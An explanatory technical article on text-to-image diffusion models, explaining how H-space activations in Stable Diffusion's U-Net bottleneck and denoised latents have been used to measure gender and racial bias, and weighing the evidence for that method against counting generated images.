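# Using H-space activations of diffusion models to measure social bias in generated images

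## How diffusion models make images and how their social bias is usually measured

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In many of these models, the network that removes the noise has a compact middle layer, and researchers call the values this layer outputs H-space. Since 2024, researchers have used H-space to measure social bias. They record these values for the prompts "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", then check whether the values for "a doctor" are closer to those for the male or the female doctor. The more common method is to generate many images of doctors and count how many appear to show men and how many appear to show women. Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a 2022 model that anyone can download and examine.

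### From a prompt to a picture

When someone types "a photo of a doctor" into Stable Diffusion, a separate network called a text encoder splits the phrase into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. Together these lists make up the text embedding. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses an existing encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, without changing it, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* by CompVis, the LMU Munich group that developed the underlying method.

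*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, moved the whole diffusion process into a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A picture therefore starts as random latent values rather than random pixels. The method first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks the picture and a decoder rebuilds it. With the settings of Stable Diffusion 1, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each, so 16,384 numbers replace 786,432.

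Because a new image has no original to shrink, the program fills the grid with random values set by a number called the seed. Two images made with the same seed start from identical noise, so if the other settings also match, any difference between them comes from the wording of the prompts. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) used this in *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* to compare neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same sentence.

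The U-Net, the model's central network, then removes noise from the latent over many rounds. In each round, it takes in the noisy latent, the text embedding and the timestep, which is the current position between pure noise and finished image, and estimates the noise in the latent. A fixed formula subtracts part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the U-Net. Stable Diffusion's training divides the path into 1,000 timesteps, but generation often uses only 30 to 50 of them. The last round produces the denoised latent, $z_0$, which the decoder turns into pixels in a single pass.

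The U-Net learns its job from captioned pictures. During training, a program adds noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a real picture and adjusts the network to shrink the gap between that noise and the network's guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at timestep $t$, $\tau(y)$ is the text embedding of the caption $y$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net's prediction. The formula contains no term for who appears in the picture. If most training pictures with "doctor" in the caption show men, a network that predicts the noise well will have learned that skew.

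### The U-Net and its middle

The first half of the U-Net shrinks its input. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the grid goes from 64 cells a side to 32, 16 and then 8, while the number of values per cell grows to 1,280. A middle block processes the grid at this smallest size, and the second half enlarges it back to 64 by 64. Shrinking loses fine detail, so the U-Net has skip connections, which carry features from the first half to the second without passing through the middle block.

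The prompt enters at several of these levels, through layers known as cross-attention. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, each position in the image grid supplies a query and each piece of the text embedding supplies a key and a value. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of a key. In plain terms, a position whose query matches the key of "doctor" takes in more of that token's value. The middle block has a cross-attention layer too, so the prompt affects its output directly as well as through the levels before it.

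*Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) defines H-space as the output of the middle layer of the U-Net, and one such output is usually written $h$. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, $h$ consists of 1,280 values at each of 8 by 8 positions, or 81,920 numbers. This is five times as many numbers as the latent holds, so the middle block, which people call the bottleneck, is narrow only in its spatial dimensions.

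Researchers use "latent space" for both the denoised latent and $h$. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, finds the term also applied to the starting noise and the text encoder's output. The U-Net produces a new $h$ at every timestep, whereas the denoised latent exists only at the end. Schaerf describes $h$ as a grid of vectors in which the top-left vector mainly carries information about the top left of the image. Because of the skip connections, $h$ cannot account for the whole image. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, say it accounts for most of the high-level content. Some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, use a transformer instead of a U-Net, so they don't have the middle block that produces $h$.

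### What counts as social bias

A neutral prompt names a person or a profession without stating gender, race or another social attribute. A model shows social bias if such a prompt yields one group far more often than others, or if its pictures give a group stereotyped traits that nobody requested. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls the first representation bias and the second stereotyping bias. Its example of stereotyping bias is the prompt "a person stealing", for which an earlier study got pictures of people with dark skin. The makers of Stable Diffusion acknowledged in its model card that "white and western cultures are often set as the default".

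None of this establishes what the right shares would be. Smith and colleagues use the word "fairness" only for measurements against a stated target. The two main candidates in the literature for target shares are an equal split and the proportions in the real population. Women hold 31% of chief executive jobs in the United States, so a model that drew women in 31% of its pictures of chief executives would match the workforce but fall well short of an equal split.

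A skew in the generated images, such as a high share of men among 100 doctors, is also different from an association inside the model. An association exists when, for instance, the network's internal values for "a doctor" resemble those for "a male doctor" more than those for "a female doctor". Either can change without the other. Some developers add a randomly chosen attribute, such as "female", whenever a prompt names a profession. This makes the counts look better but leaves the network unchanged, which is why Smith and colleagues regard the remedy as superficial. *BiasMap* (2025), a study of cross-attention in Stable Diffusion, raises the related concern that stereotypes often persist inside a model even after someone has corrected its training data.

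The association can also start in the text encoder, before the U-Net does any denoising. Smith and colleagues point out that this happens if the encoder places "doctor" near male terms.

### Counting images

Researchers usually measure bias by writing a neutral prompt, generating a batch of images from different seeds, labelling the apparent gender or race of each person, and comparing the groups' shares. Software usually does the labelling, and it makes errors. *BAFIS* (2026), a dataset on occupational bias, used one program to locate the faces and another, FairFace, to assign gender and ethnicity. A common batch size is 100 images per prompt. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses it for prompts that mention an occupation, a place or a surname but never a race.

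Measuring bias this way can take thousands of images. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They used five wordings per occupation and made 20 images per wording with each model, for a total of 8,000 images. Of these, 76.4% showed men. The share of scientists shown as men ranged from 82 to 99%, although women make up 48% of that workforce in the United States.

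Even so, 100 images per occupation and model leave a margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points near an even split ($1.96 \times \sqrt{0.25/100}$), and 16 of the 80 combinations fell within that margin. Halving it would take four times as many images. The study's comparisons between wordings are less reliable, because each wording got only 20 images. With so few, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split occupation. Gupta and Brown report average standard deviations of 9.6 to 13.3 points between wordings, so much of what they describe as sensitivity to phrasing could be noise.

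People can label the images instead of software. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, generated 1,344 portraits in spring 2025 with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. They worked in two rounds four weeks apart, in case the platforms changed. For 576 of the portraits, they used the prompt "color portrait photograph of a person", or the same prompt with "warm person" or "competent person". One author sorted the pictures into women and men. A second author independently sorted a fifth of them and agreed every time.

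| Share of images showing women (64 images per cell) | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| SDXL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |

Weinmann and colleagues expected the plain prompt to yield mostly men, but it yielded mostly women. Adding "competent" to the prompt raised the share of men across the three platforms from 26.6% to 76.6%. With SDXL, the number of women fell from 56 in 64 pictures to none, though with a sample that small the true share of women could still be up to about 5%. Adding "warm" made almost no difference, possibly because the word also suggests temperature; they mention woolly hats in the pictures.

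The 87.5% may differ from Gupta and Brown's result for SDXL, which was 81% men, because Gupta and Brown asked for occupations and Weinmann and colleagues asked for a person. A count from one prompt wording may not hold for another. Weinmann and colleagues suspect that the phrase "color portrait" may itself make a model produce more women. They also suggest that companies may have already adjusted their systems to counter male defaults.

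Weinmann and colleagues used the remaining 768 portraits, generated from prompts for "a man" or "a woman", to measure how the people looked. Women's heads were tilted by 7.7 degrees on average, compared with 5.6 for men. Women also smiled more strongly on the platforms that produced smiles, though almost nobody smiled in Midjourney's portraits. Men's faces filled more of the frame, except in SDXL. Counting women and men would not have revealed these differences, and each trait needed its own measuring procedure.

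### Comparing vectors

To compare internal states, a researcher needs a number for how alike two vectors are. The usual choice is cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. If $h$ had only two values instead of 81,920, a model might give (4, 3) for "a doctor", (1, 0) for "a male doctor" and (0, 1) for "a female doctor". The neutral vector has length 5, so its cosine is 4/5 with the male vector and 3/5 with the female vector. The distances are therefore 0.2 and 0.4, which places the neutral vector closer to the male one. Doubling the neutral vector to (8, 6) would not change these distances, because they depend only on the angle. However, every coordinate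 contributes to the distance, so a difference in background or lighting between two prompts can change it as much as a difference in gender.

Such a comparison is fast. In *SCALEX*, the main application of H-space to bias, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) needed about 1.1 seconds per prompt to extract a vector from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one graphics card. They also object that most audits fix their categories in advance and so miss associations nobody thought to look for, such as chopsticks appearing every time with Chinese food. But a fast score is of little use if it disagrees with the images the model generates. The question is whether the network's internal state can show bias with less computation than counting images, or more fully, and whether the vectors can replace the images.

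## What the bottleneck of the network encodes

H-space was a by-product of research on image editing. In generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, an editor could find a vector that added a smile to one face and reuse it on other faces. Diffusion models had no obvious place to do this. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) looked for one in frozen models, whose weights they left unchanged. Earlier researchers had found that changing the starting noise distorts the picture or alters the wrong thing, so Kwon and colleagues turned to the U-Net's output, the predicted noise.

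### Why shifting the predicted noise changes so little

The models in these experiments denoise pixels directly, so $x_t$ here stands for a noisy picture rather than a noisy latent. In the deterministic version of the process, one denoising step computes

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

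where $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\alpha_t$ runs from almost 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished picture. $P_t$ is the current estimate of the finished picture. $D_t$ puts back as much noise as the next timestep should still have.

Anyone who adds a shift $\Delta\epsilon$ to the predicted noise therefore changes the result twice, in opposite directions, because $P_t$ subtracts the noise and $D_t$ adds it. Theorem 1 of the paper gives the remainder:

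$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t} - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\;\Delta\epsilon$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the small amount of noise that separates two neighbouring timesteps. With $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 0.001$, the first term moves the picture by −0.7075 times the shift and the second by +0.7068 times, for a net change of −0.0007 times the shift. Kwon and colleagues also added random noise to both terms and got a picture that looked identical to the original.

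Their remedy was to shift the noise in $P_t$ only and leave $D_t$ alone. They named this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

The cancellation is less complete than the theorem's word "negligible" suggests. The proof covers a single small step. Sampling in fewer, larger steps, with $\beta_t$ at 0.1, would leave about 8% of the shift, and remainders that point the same way add up over many steps. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas and colleagues applied their bottleneck shifts to both terms and still got the edits they wanted. They found that Asyrp amplifies an edit, and that a stronger shift without Asyrp gives a very similar picture. Omitting Asyrp also halves the computation, since Asyrp runs the U-Net twice per step.

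### Moving the shift to the bottleneck

Asyrp made it possible to edit one picture by shifting its predicted noise, but the same shift distorted other pictures. So Kwon and colleagues moved the shift into the network. They added a vector $\Delta h_t$ to the output of the middle block and let the second half of the U-Net turn the altered $h_t$ into a new noise prediction:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

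To find $\Delta h_t$ for a smile, they used CLIP, which has an image encoder as well as a text encoder and places pictures and phrases in one common space. They looked for the shift that minimises

$$L = \lambda_1\left(1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert \Delta I\rVert\,\lVert \Delta T\rVert}\right) + \lambda_2\,\big\lvert P_t^{\text{edit}} - P_t^{\text{source}}\big\rvert$$

where $\Delta T$ is the step in CLIP's space from "face" to "smiling face" and $\Delta I$ is the step from the original picture to the edited one. The first part rewards a change in the right direction and the second penalises changing more of the picture than necessary. A shift found this way reflects CLIP's associations with the word as well as the diffusion model's.

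For most of their images, they trained a small extra network to produce $\Delta h_t$ from $h_t$ and the timestep. Training took about 20 minutes on three GPUs with 1,000 sample images. They applied the shift only early in the process, when the broad content of an image forms. For a smile, they applied it from timestep 1,000 to 513.

They chose the middle block because it has the smallest grid and no skip connection feeds directly into it. As a check, they trained the same edit on the other layers. Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the picture. The layers just before and after the middle block worked, but only with laborious tuning, and later layers produced severe artefacts.

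### The evidence for four properties

Kwon and colleagues attributed four properties to H-space: homogeneity, linearity, robustness, and consistency across timesteps. All four concern the effect of adding a shift to $h$, so they don't by themselves show that $h$ is a better thing to measure.

Homogeneity means that one shift has the same effect on different pictures. "Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space" reports that a shift $\Delta h_t$ optimised to make one face smile also made other faces smile. A shift in the predicted noise, optimised the same way, distorted the other faces, even in the best example the researchers could find. The average of the shifts for 20 random samples worked almost exactly as well as a shift computed for the individual picture.

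In a test of linearity, multiplying the smile shift by different factors made smiles gradually stronger or weaker. Negative factors pushed the expression the other way, although the training had never included that direction. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal", in pairs or all three at once, produced a face with the combined changes.

To test robustness, Kwon and colleagues added a random vector in H-space with the same length as the smile shift, and the picture stayed realistic with small changes. At three times that length, the pictures varied more and still looked realistic. A random vector in the space of the predicted noise, as long as the corresponding smile shift there, severely damaged the picture. This could mean that H-space is full of meaningful pictures, or that the second half of the U-Net gets so much through the skip connections that disturbing $h$ can do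 only limited harm. But when Haas and colleagues enlarged random shifts further, the picture degraded rapidly.

Consistency across timesteps means that the same shift works at different points of the denoising process. Kwon and colleagues averaged the smile shift over all the timesteps of the editing interval and used that average at every step. The results looked similar to those from separate shifts for each timestep, with occasional small differences in the hair. But the individual shifts differed more from the average as the picture neared completion, and Kwon and colleagues suspected that the consistency declines towards the end. Consistency of the shifts doesn't imply that $h$ itself stays the same from one timestep to the next.

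Most of this evidence is example pictures, with no count of how often a transferred shift fails. The main numbers come from a study in which 80 people compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, an earlier method that retrains the whole diffusion model for each edit. Participants saw 40 sets of original pictures with both edited versions, and chose between the edits on quality, naturalness of the change and overall impression. Overall, Asyrp won 94.9% of the choices for smiling and sad faces, 63.1% for faces turned into Pixar characters or Neanderthals, and 76.8% for churches.

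The widest margin is also the least reliable, because DiffusionCLIP had no official trained models for smiling and sad faces and Kwon and colleagues had to train them themselves. More importantly for H-space, the participants judged two editing methods and never compared shifts in $h$ with shifts anywhere else. Their votes therefore support the claim that Asyrp makes good edits but provide little evidence about the four properties.

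A project group's 2023 reproduction, *asyrp extension*, produced the same kinds of edits for both ordinary and unusual attributes. The group also confirmed linearity for the smile edit at strengths from −1 to 1. They could not replicate the directional CLIP scores, which measure how closely the change in the picture follows the change in the text. Their two sets of results scored higher than the original for the Neanderthal edit (0.913 and 0.952, against 0.805) but lower for tanned skin (0.933 and 0.973, against 0.991). Because the differences go in both directions, they don't suggest that the original scores were exaggerated, but they make the exact values hard to rely on.

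### Models without prompts

All of these experiments used models that work on pixels and take no text prompt. Most were trained on a single type of picture: celebrity faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or painted portraits. Kwon and colleagues wrote that latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion needed separate research, because their structural differences could change what the bottleneck means.

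They also tried a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of object. Edits still worked, but $h$ did not group neatly by type of object. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different values of $h$, and the researchers had to collect similar pictures before they could find a usable direction. A text-to-image model covers a far wider range of subjects than ImageNet.

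Another limit they reported is that their edits mostly changed attributes of the main subject and seldom changed the overall style or peripheral objects. This matters less for research on attributes such as the perceived gender of a doctor than for research on stereotypes in the background, which can appear in the room the doctor stands in or the things on the desk.

### Gender as a direction

Kwon and colleagues needed a text description for every edit, but Haas and colleagues found directions without one, which shows more about how the space is organised. They generated random faces with a model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and saved $h$ at every timestep. Then, without labelling any images, they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Several of the leading directions had a clear meaning, including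 gender, head pose, age and smiling. With models trained on churches and bedrooms, the same analysis produced directions that were much harder to interpret. Part of the success with faces may therefore come from the data, because celebrity portraits are framed alike and differ in a limited number of ways.

These directions mostly change a face as a whole. For local changes, Haas and colleagues asked which small shifts in $h$ alter the predicted noise most for one particular picture. The answer comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives

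$$J_t = \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

whose leading right singular vectors are the shifts with the largest effect. The full matrix is too big to compute, so they approximated these vectors by repeated multiplication. The results included opening the eyes, closing the mouth and raising the eyebrows, and directions found on one face had similar effects on others.

Their third method is closest to what a bias researcher would do. They had a classifier score generated faces for an attribute, took the faces with the highest and lowest scores, and averaged the difference in $h$ between the two groups. A few labelled examples were enough to find a smile direction in H-space, while finding one in the starting noise took more than 200.

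The directions from this method were badly entangled. Haas and colleagues edited 100 random faces along each direction, used CLIP to score how much each attribute changed, and repeated this ten times. They then removed the overlap by projection. To take the influence of direction $v_2$ out of direction $v_1$, they computed

$$v_{1\perp2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

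| Edit | Change in that attribute | Change in gender | Change in that attribute after projection | Change in gender after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Before the projection, adding glasses changed the gender score twice as much as it changed the glasses score. The gender score moved by the same 0.66 in three of the four rows, which may be a ceiling in the measure, so the exact ratio means little. The entanglement is still plausible, because if the people with glasses in the training photographs are mostly older men, the average difference between faces with and without glasses also includes differences in age and gender.

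This is a kind of social bias, and its presence in $h$ is encouraging for measuring bias there. But it also complicates the measurement. Cosine distance over the whole of $h$ includes no such projection, so a difference between two prompts that looks like gender may come partly from age or eyewear.

### Face shape in the bottleneck, skin colour elsewhere

Haas and colleagues swapped $h$ between two generated faces while keeping the noise fixed. This swapped high-level features such as gender but left the backgrounds unchanged.

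*Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024), by the three researchers who introduced H-space, examines the same kind of swap more closely. Simply replacing $h$ brought in the other person but severely degraded the picture, and the paper traces the damage to the skip connections. Within one picture, the length of $h$ and the length of the features in the matching skip connection rise and fall together, with a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more that is strongest near the start of denoising. Between different pictures, the correlation is about zero, so an $h$ taken from another picture doesn't fit the skip features. Rescaling the new $h$ to the length of the old one and blending the two gradually reduced the artefacts.

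They then asked 50 people which of the two source pictures each feature of the blended face came from. Participants traced glasses to the picture that supplied $h$ in 94% of answers, the jaw line in 75%, the nose in 72%, the expression in 63% and the eyes in 56%. They traced hair colour to the other picture in 96% of answers, skin colour in 94% and make-up in 91%.

The method's calibration step restores features of the original picture, such as make-up and hair colour, so it may have exaggerated the split. This step did not create the split, however, because replacement without calibration also kept the original colour distribution and background.

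In this face model, changing $h$ alters the shape of a face much more readily than its skin tone, which matters for measuring racial bias. Gender cues are divided as well, since a separate analysis with CLIP grouped a square jaw with the features that come from $h$, and beards, hairstyles and make-up with the rest. However, $h$ may still contain information about skin colour. A swap only tests whether $h$ controls a feature of the picture, and a classifier trained on $h$ might detect features that $h$ doesn't control.

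### What prompts do to H-space

For text-to-image models, the influence of the prompt on the bottleneck matters most. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, studied it through the link between the noisy input $x_t$ and $h_t$. They wanted to know which small changes to the input have the largest effect on $h$, and measured the size of a change $v$ by its effect there:

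$$\lVert v \rVert^2_{\text{pb}} = v^{\top} J^{\top} J\, v, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The 50 or so changes to $x_t$ that affect $h$ most, and the directions in H-space that they produce, describe how $h$ can vary around one picture. Moving $x_t$ along one of these changes at a single timestep was enough to edit age, gender or species. The formula assumes that H-space is flat, so that distances are measured in straight lines. Park and colleagues based this assumption on the linearity that Kwon and colleagues had observed, and did not establish it independently.

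They compared these sets of directions between pictures by measuring the angles between them. Across pairs drawn from 15 samples, the sets were most similar at the first timestep and became less similar as denoising went on. An edit found on one picture transferred well to others at the start but poorly once denoising was 40% complete, so homogeneity holds mainly at the early timesteps.

Park and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with 50 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Captions with similar meanings, as measured by CLIP, led to similar sets of directions in H-space. This relationship was strong early in the generation process and weakened later. After about 30% of the process, the sets for different prompts began to grow more alike, which suggests that the text has less and less influence on how $h$ can vary.

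This is the most direct early evidence that the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion reflects the meaning of a prompt. However, it concerns the directions in which $h$ can change, whereas a bias score compares values of $h$, and two prompts could share the same directions and still produce quite different values. Some edits in Stable Diffusion also changed the picture abruptly, so the smooth behaviour seen in face models only partly carried over. Entanglement appeared again in a model of faces, where adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man. Park and colleagues attributed this to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data.

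### What bypasses the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion

Jeong and colleagues piloted their blending method on Stable Diffusion and found a similar but less clear effect. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) later tested a more drastic intervention in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*. They generated a picture A and stored $h$ and the skip features at every timestep. They then generated a picture B from the same starting noise with a different prompt, replacing one part of its features with A's as it formed.

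Replacing $h$ had an almost imperceptible effect on the finished picture, and replacing the group of skip connections closest to the bottleneck had nearly as little. Replacing the next group outward, where the grid measures 16 by 16, had a large effect. With an elephant as A and a zebra as B, the result kept the elephant's outline and the savannah behind it but took on the zebra's stripes and colours. Replacing the third group only distorted the picture at random, and replacing the fourth gave a result like one photograph laid over another.

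Schaerf and colleagues note that this contradicts the findings from models without prompts. They illustrate the comparison with example pictures but give no measure of how much each swap changed, and examples of an elephant and a zebra are not direct evidence about gender. Still, swapping a feature that strongly affects the picture should have changed it visibly.

The likely explanation is cross-attention in the second half of the U-Net. The later layers still receive B's prompt after A's $h$ is inserted, so they can restore the zebra. A face model without prompts has no such input to its later layers, so replacing $h$ changes the person. If this is right, the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion may well hold a representation of "a doctor" that skews male, but the same skew would also reach the image by other routes, and correcting $h$ alone might not change who appears.

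A distance between two $h$ vectors can also miss differences carried by the skip connections, most clearly differences in layout. If Stable Diffusion determines composition mainly in the 16-by-16 connections, a researcher who records only the bottleneck could easily overlook differences such as the tighter framing of men's faces in some of Weinmann and colleagues' portraits.

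## Whether H-space is more stable than the denoised latent

The denoised latent, $z_0$, is the obvious alternative to $h$ for measuring bias. The decoder produces the whole image from it, so it includes the differences in layout that bypass the bottleneck through the skip connections. The same cosine formula also works on it. Its main drawback is that it takes longer to obtain, because it exists only after the last denoising step. A group at Osaka University used it to measure gender bias in 2023, before researchers used H-space for that purpose.

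### A male default in the denoised latent

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, investigated at which stage of generation gender bias appears. They collected image captions in which "person" or "people" was the only word for a human being, then replaced that word with "woman" or "man" (or the plural). This gave them triplets of prompts that differ only in that word. Their main set had 418 triplets from GCC, a collection of captioned web images. They ran every prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 with five seeds, using the same seeds for all three prompts in a triplet, which produced 6,270 images per version.

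They then measured the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between the neutral version and each gendered version, for both the text embeddings and the denoised latents. They compared the finished images using several other measures.

| Average similarity to the neutral prompt | Text embedding, feminine | Text embedding, masculine | Denoised latent, feminine | Denoised latent, masculine |
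|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

In all three versions, the denoised latent for "person" was closer to the one for "man". Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four more sets of prompts: captions from COCO, TextCaps and Flickr30k, and 811 sentences about professions that ChatGPT wrote. These added about 227,000 images per version. In all twelve new comparisons, the denoised latent for the neutral prompt was closer to the one for the masculine prompt, by 0.008 to 0.034, so it consistently detects a male default.

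Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the text embedding and carries through to the image. Their results for profession sentences fit this conclusion less well. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, the text embedding of the neutral sentence was almost equally close to those of the feminine (0.85784) and masculine (0.85783) sentences, yet its denoised latents were closer to the masculine ones, by 0.013 and 0.019. Either part of the bias arises after the text encoder, or the average cosine similarity between text embeddings doesn't capture it.

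They also examined what differs in the pictures. Object-detection software listed the things in each image, and they gave every object $o$ a bias score. When the two sets of prompts are the same size, as they are here, the score is

$$BS(o) = \frac{C_m(o)}{C_m(o) + C_f(o)}$$

where $C_m$ and $C_f$ count how often the object appears with masculine and feminine prompts. A score of 0.5 means equally often. For Flickr30k captions in version 2.0, bow ties scored 1 and baseball teams 0.91, while salads scored 0.22 and families 0.11. The objects in the neutral images resembled those in the masculine images more closely in every version and every prompt set.

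Most of the differences involved things not named in the prompt, such as clothing and background. In four of the five prompt sets, gender did not significantly affect which of the objects named in the prompt appeared. COCO was the exception, but it is by far the largest set, so even a very small difference there becomes statistically significant.

Wu and colleagues also compared the images' layout using SSIM, which measures structural similarity region by region. In version 1.4, the neutral image scored 0.516 with the feminine one and 0.543 with the masculine one, so changing "person" to "woman" altered the layout somewhat more than changing it to "man" did.

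### Where the stability claim comes from

Zeng and colleagues modelled their comparison of profession prompts on this work. They cite the extended version, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, and say they chose H-space because it is "more stable than denoised latents" and needs no external object detector. Comparing denoised latents doesn't need a detector either, so the second reason favors H-space only over the object counts. They cite Kwon and colleagues for the claim about stability.

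But Kwon and colleagues never tested the denoised latent. They compared $h$ with the predicted noise, in models that have no compressed latent at all. Getting from their experiments to the claim in *SCALEX* takes four steps:

1. In models of faces and similar subjects, adding a learned shift to $h$ has a more consistent effect than adding one to the predicted noise.
2. The denoised latent is as unstable as the predicted noise.
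3. The same holds in Stable Diffusion.
4. If learned shifts in $h$ are stable, the values of $h$ that the network produces for a prompt are stable as well.

Only the first of these has direct support from Kwon and colleagues' experiments.

There is some basis for treating the predicted noise and the denoised latent alike. At each timestep, the predicted noise $\epsilon$ implies an estimate $\hat z_0$ of the finished latent, just as it gives the estimate $P_t$ in models that work on pixels. If two prompts start from the same noisy latent $z_t$, its contribution cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

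$$\Delta \hat z_0 = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;\Delta\epsilon$$

At the first timestep, then, the difference between "a doctor" and "a female doctor" has the same pattern in both spaces, and only its size and sign change. After that step, the two noisy latents differ and no longer cancel, and the final $z_0$ depends on all the steps. Cosine distance also compares whole vectors rather than differences, and the whole vectors are very different in the two spaces. Early on, the predicted noise is mostly the shared starting noise, while $z_0$ is the picture.

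Kwon and colleagues left Stable Diffusion to later research, and the swapping experiments by Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues suggest that findings from face models may not carry over to it. Kwon and colleagues also wrote that H-space's behavior over the timesteps had "not been fully discussed".

The weakest step is inferring that the values of $h$ are stable because the shifts are. Suppose $h$ had only two numbers, and the neutral prompt gave (5, 1) with one seed and (−3, 1) with another. Suppose also that adding "female" to the prompt always added (0, 2). The shift is then the same for both seeds, but the two neutral values point in nearly opposite directions. The cosine distance between the neutral and female values also differs, at 0.058 for the first seed and 0.106 for the second. This doesn't matter for editing an image, which only requires adding the shift, but it is a problem for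 measuring bias with cosine distance.

### Why position could disturb the denoised latent

The way the two grids are built still gives a plausible reason to prefer $h$, although neither Zeng and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested it. Each cell of the denoised latent describes a small area of the picture, 8 by 8 pixels in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The cosine compares the grids of two pictures cell by cell. If a doctor moves slightly to the left, most of the cells along the edges of the figure change, and the distance grows even though the picture still shows the same doctor.

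A row of four cells shows the effect. The background has the value 1 and the figure has the value 3. When the figure moves from the first cell to the second, the row changes from (3, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 3, 1, 1), and the cosine distance between them is 0.33. On a coarser grid that averages neighbouring pairs, both rows become (2, 1), and the distance is 0.

H-space has a coarser grid of this kind, though the U-Net does far more than take averages. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the grid is 8 by 8, and each position corresponds to an area of 64 by 64 pixels. Moving a figure by 32 pixels therefore shifts it by four cells in the latent but only half a position in $h$. Moving it from one side of the image to the other would still change $h$ a great deal, because Zeng and colleagues flatten the grid into a vector and compare it position by position. The advantage is also smaller in SDXL, where they report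 a grid of 32 by 32. At SDXL's usual image width of 1,024 pixels, a 32-pixel move is a full position.

One pattern in Wu and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They also used CLIP's image encoder, which responds more to what a picture shows than to where things are, to compare the finished images. For the COCO and Flickr30k captions, the neutral images were closer to the feminine ones than to the masculine ones in all three versions of Stable Diffusion, by 0.0004 to 0.010. This contradicts their statement that every measure favours the masculine images in every dataset. On these two sets, the male default in the denoised latent may therefore be partly due to layout. But the evidence is weak, because the differences are tiny and two other image-recognition networks, ResNet and DINO, also placed the neutral images closer to the masculine ones, as the denoised latent did.

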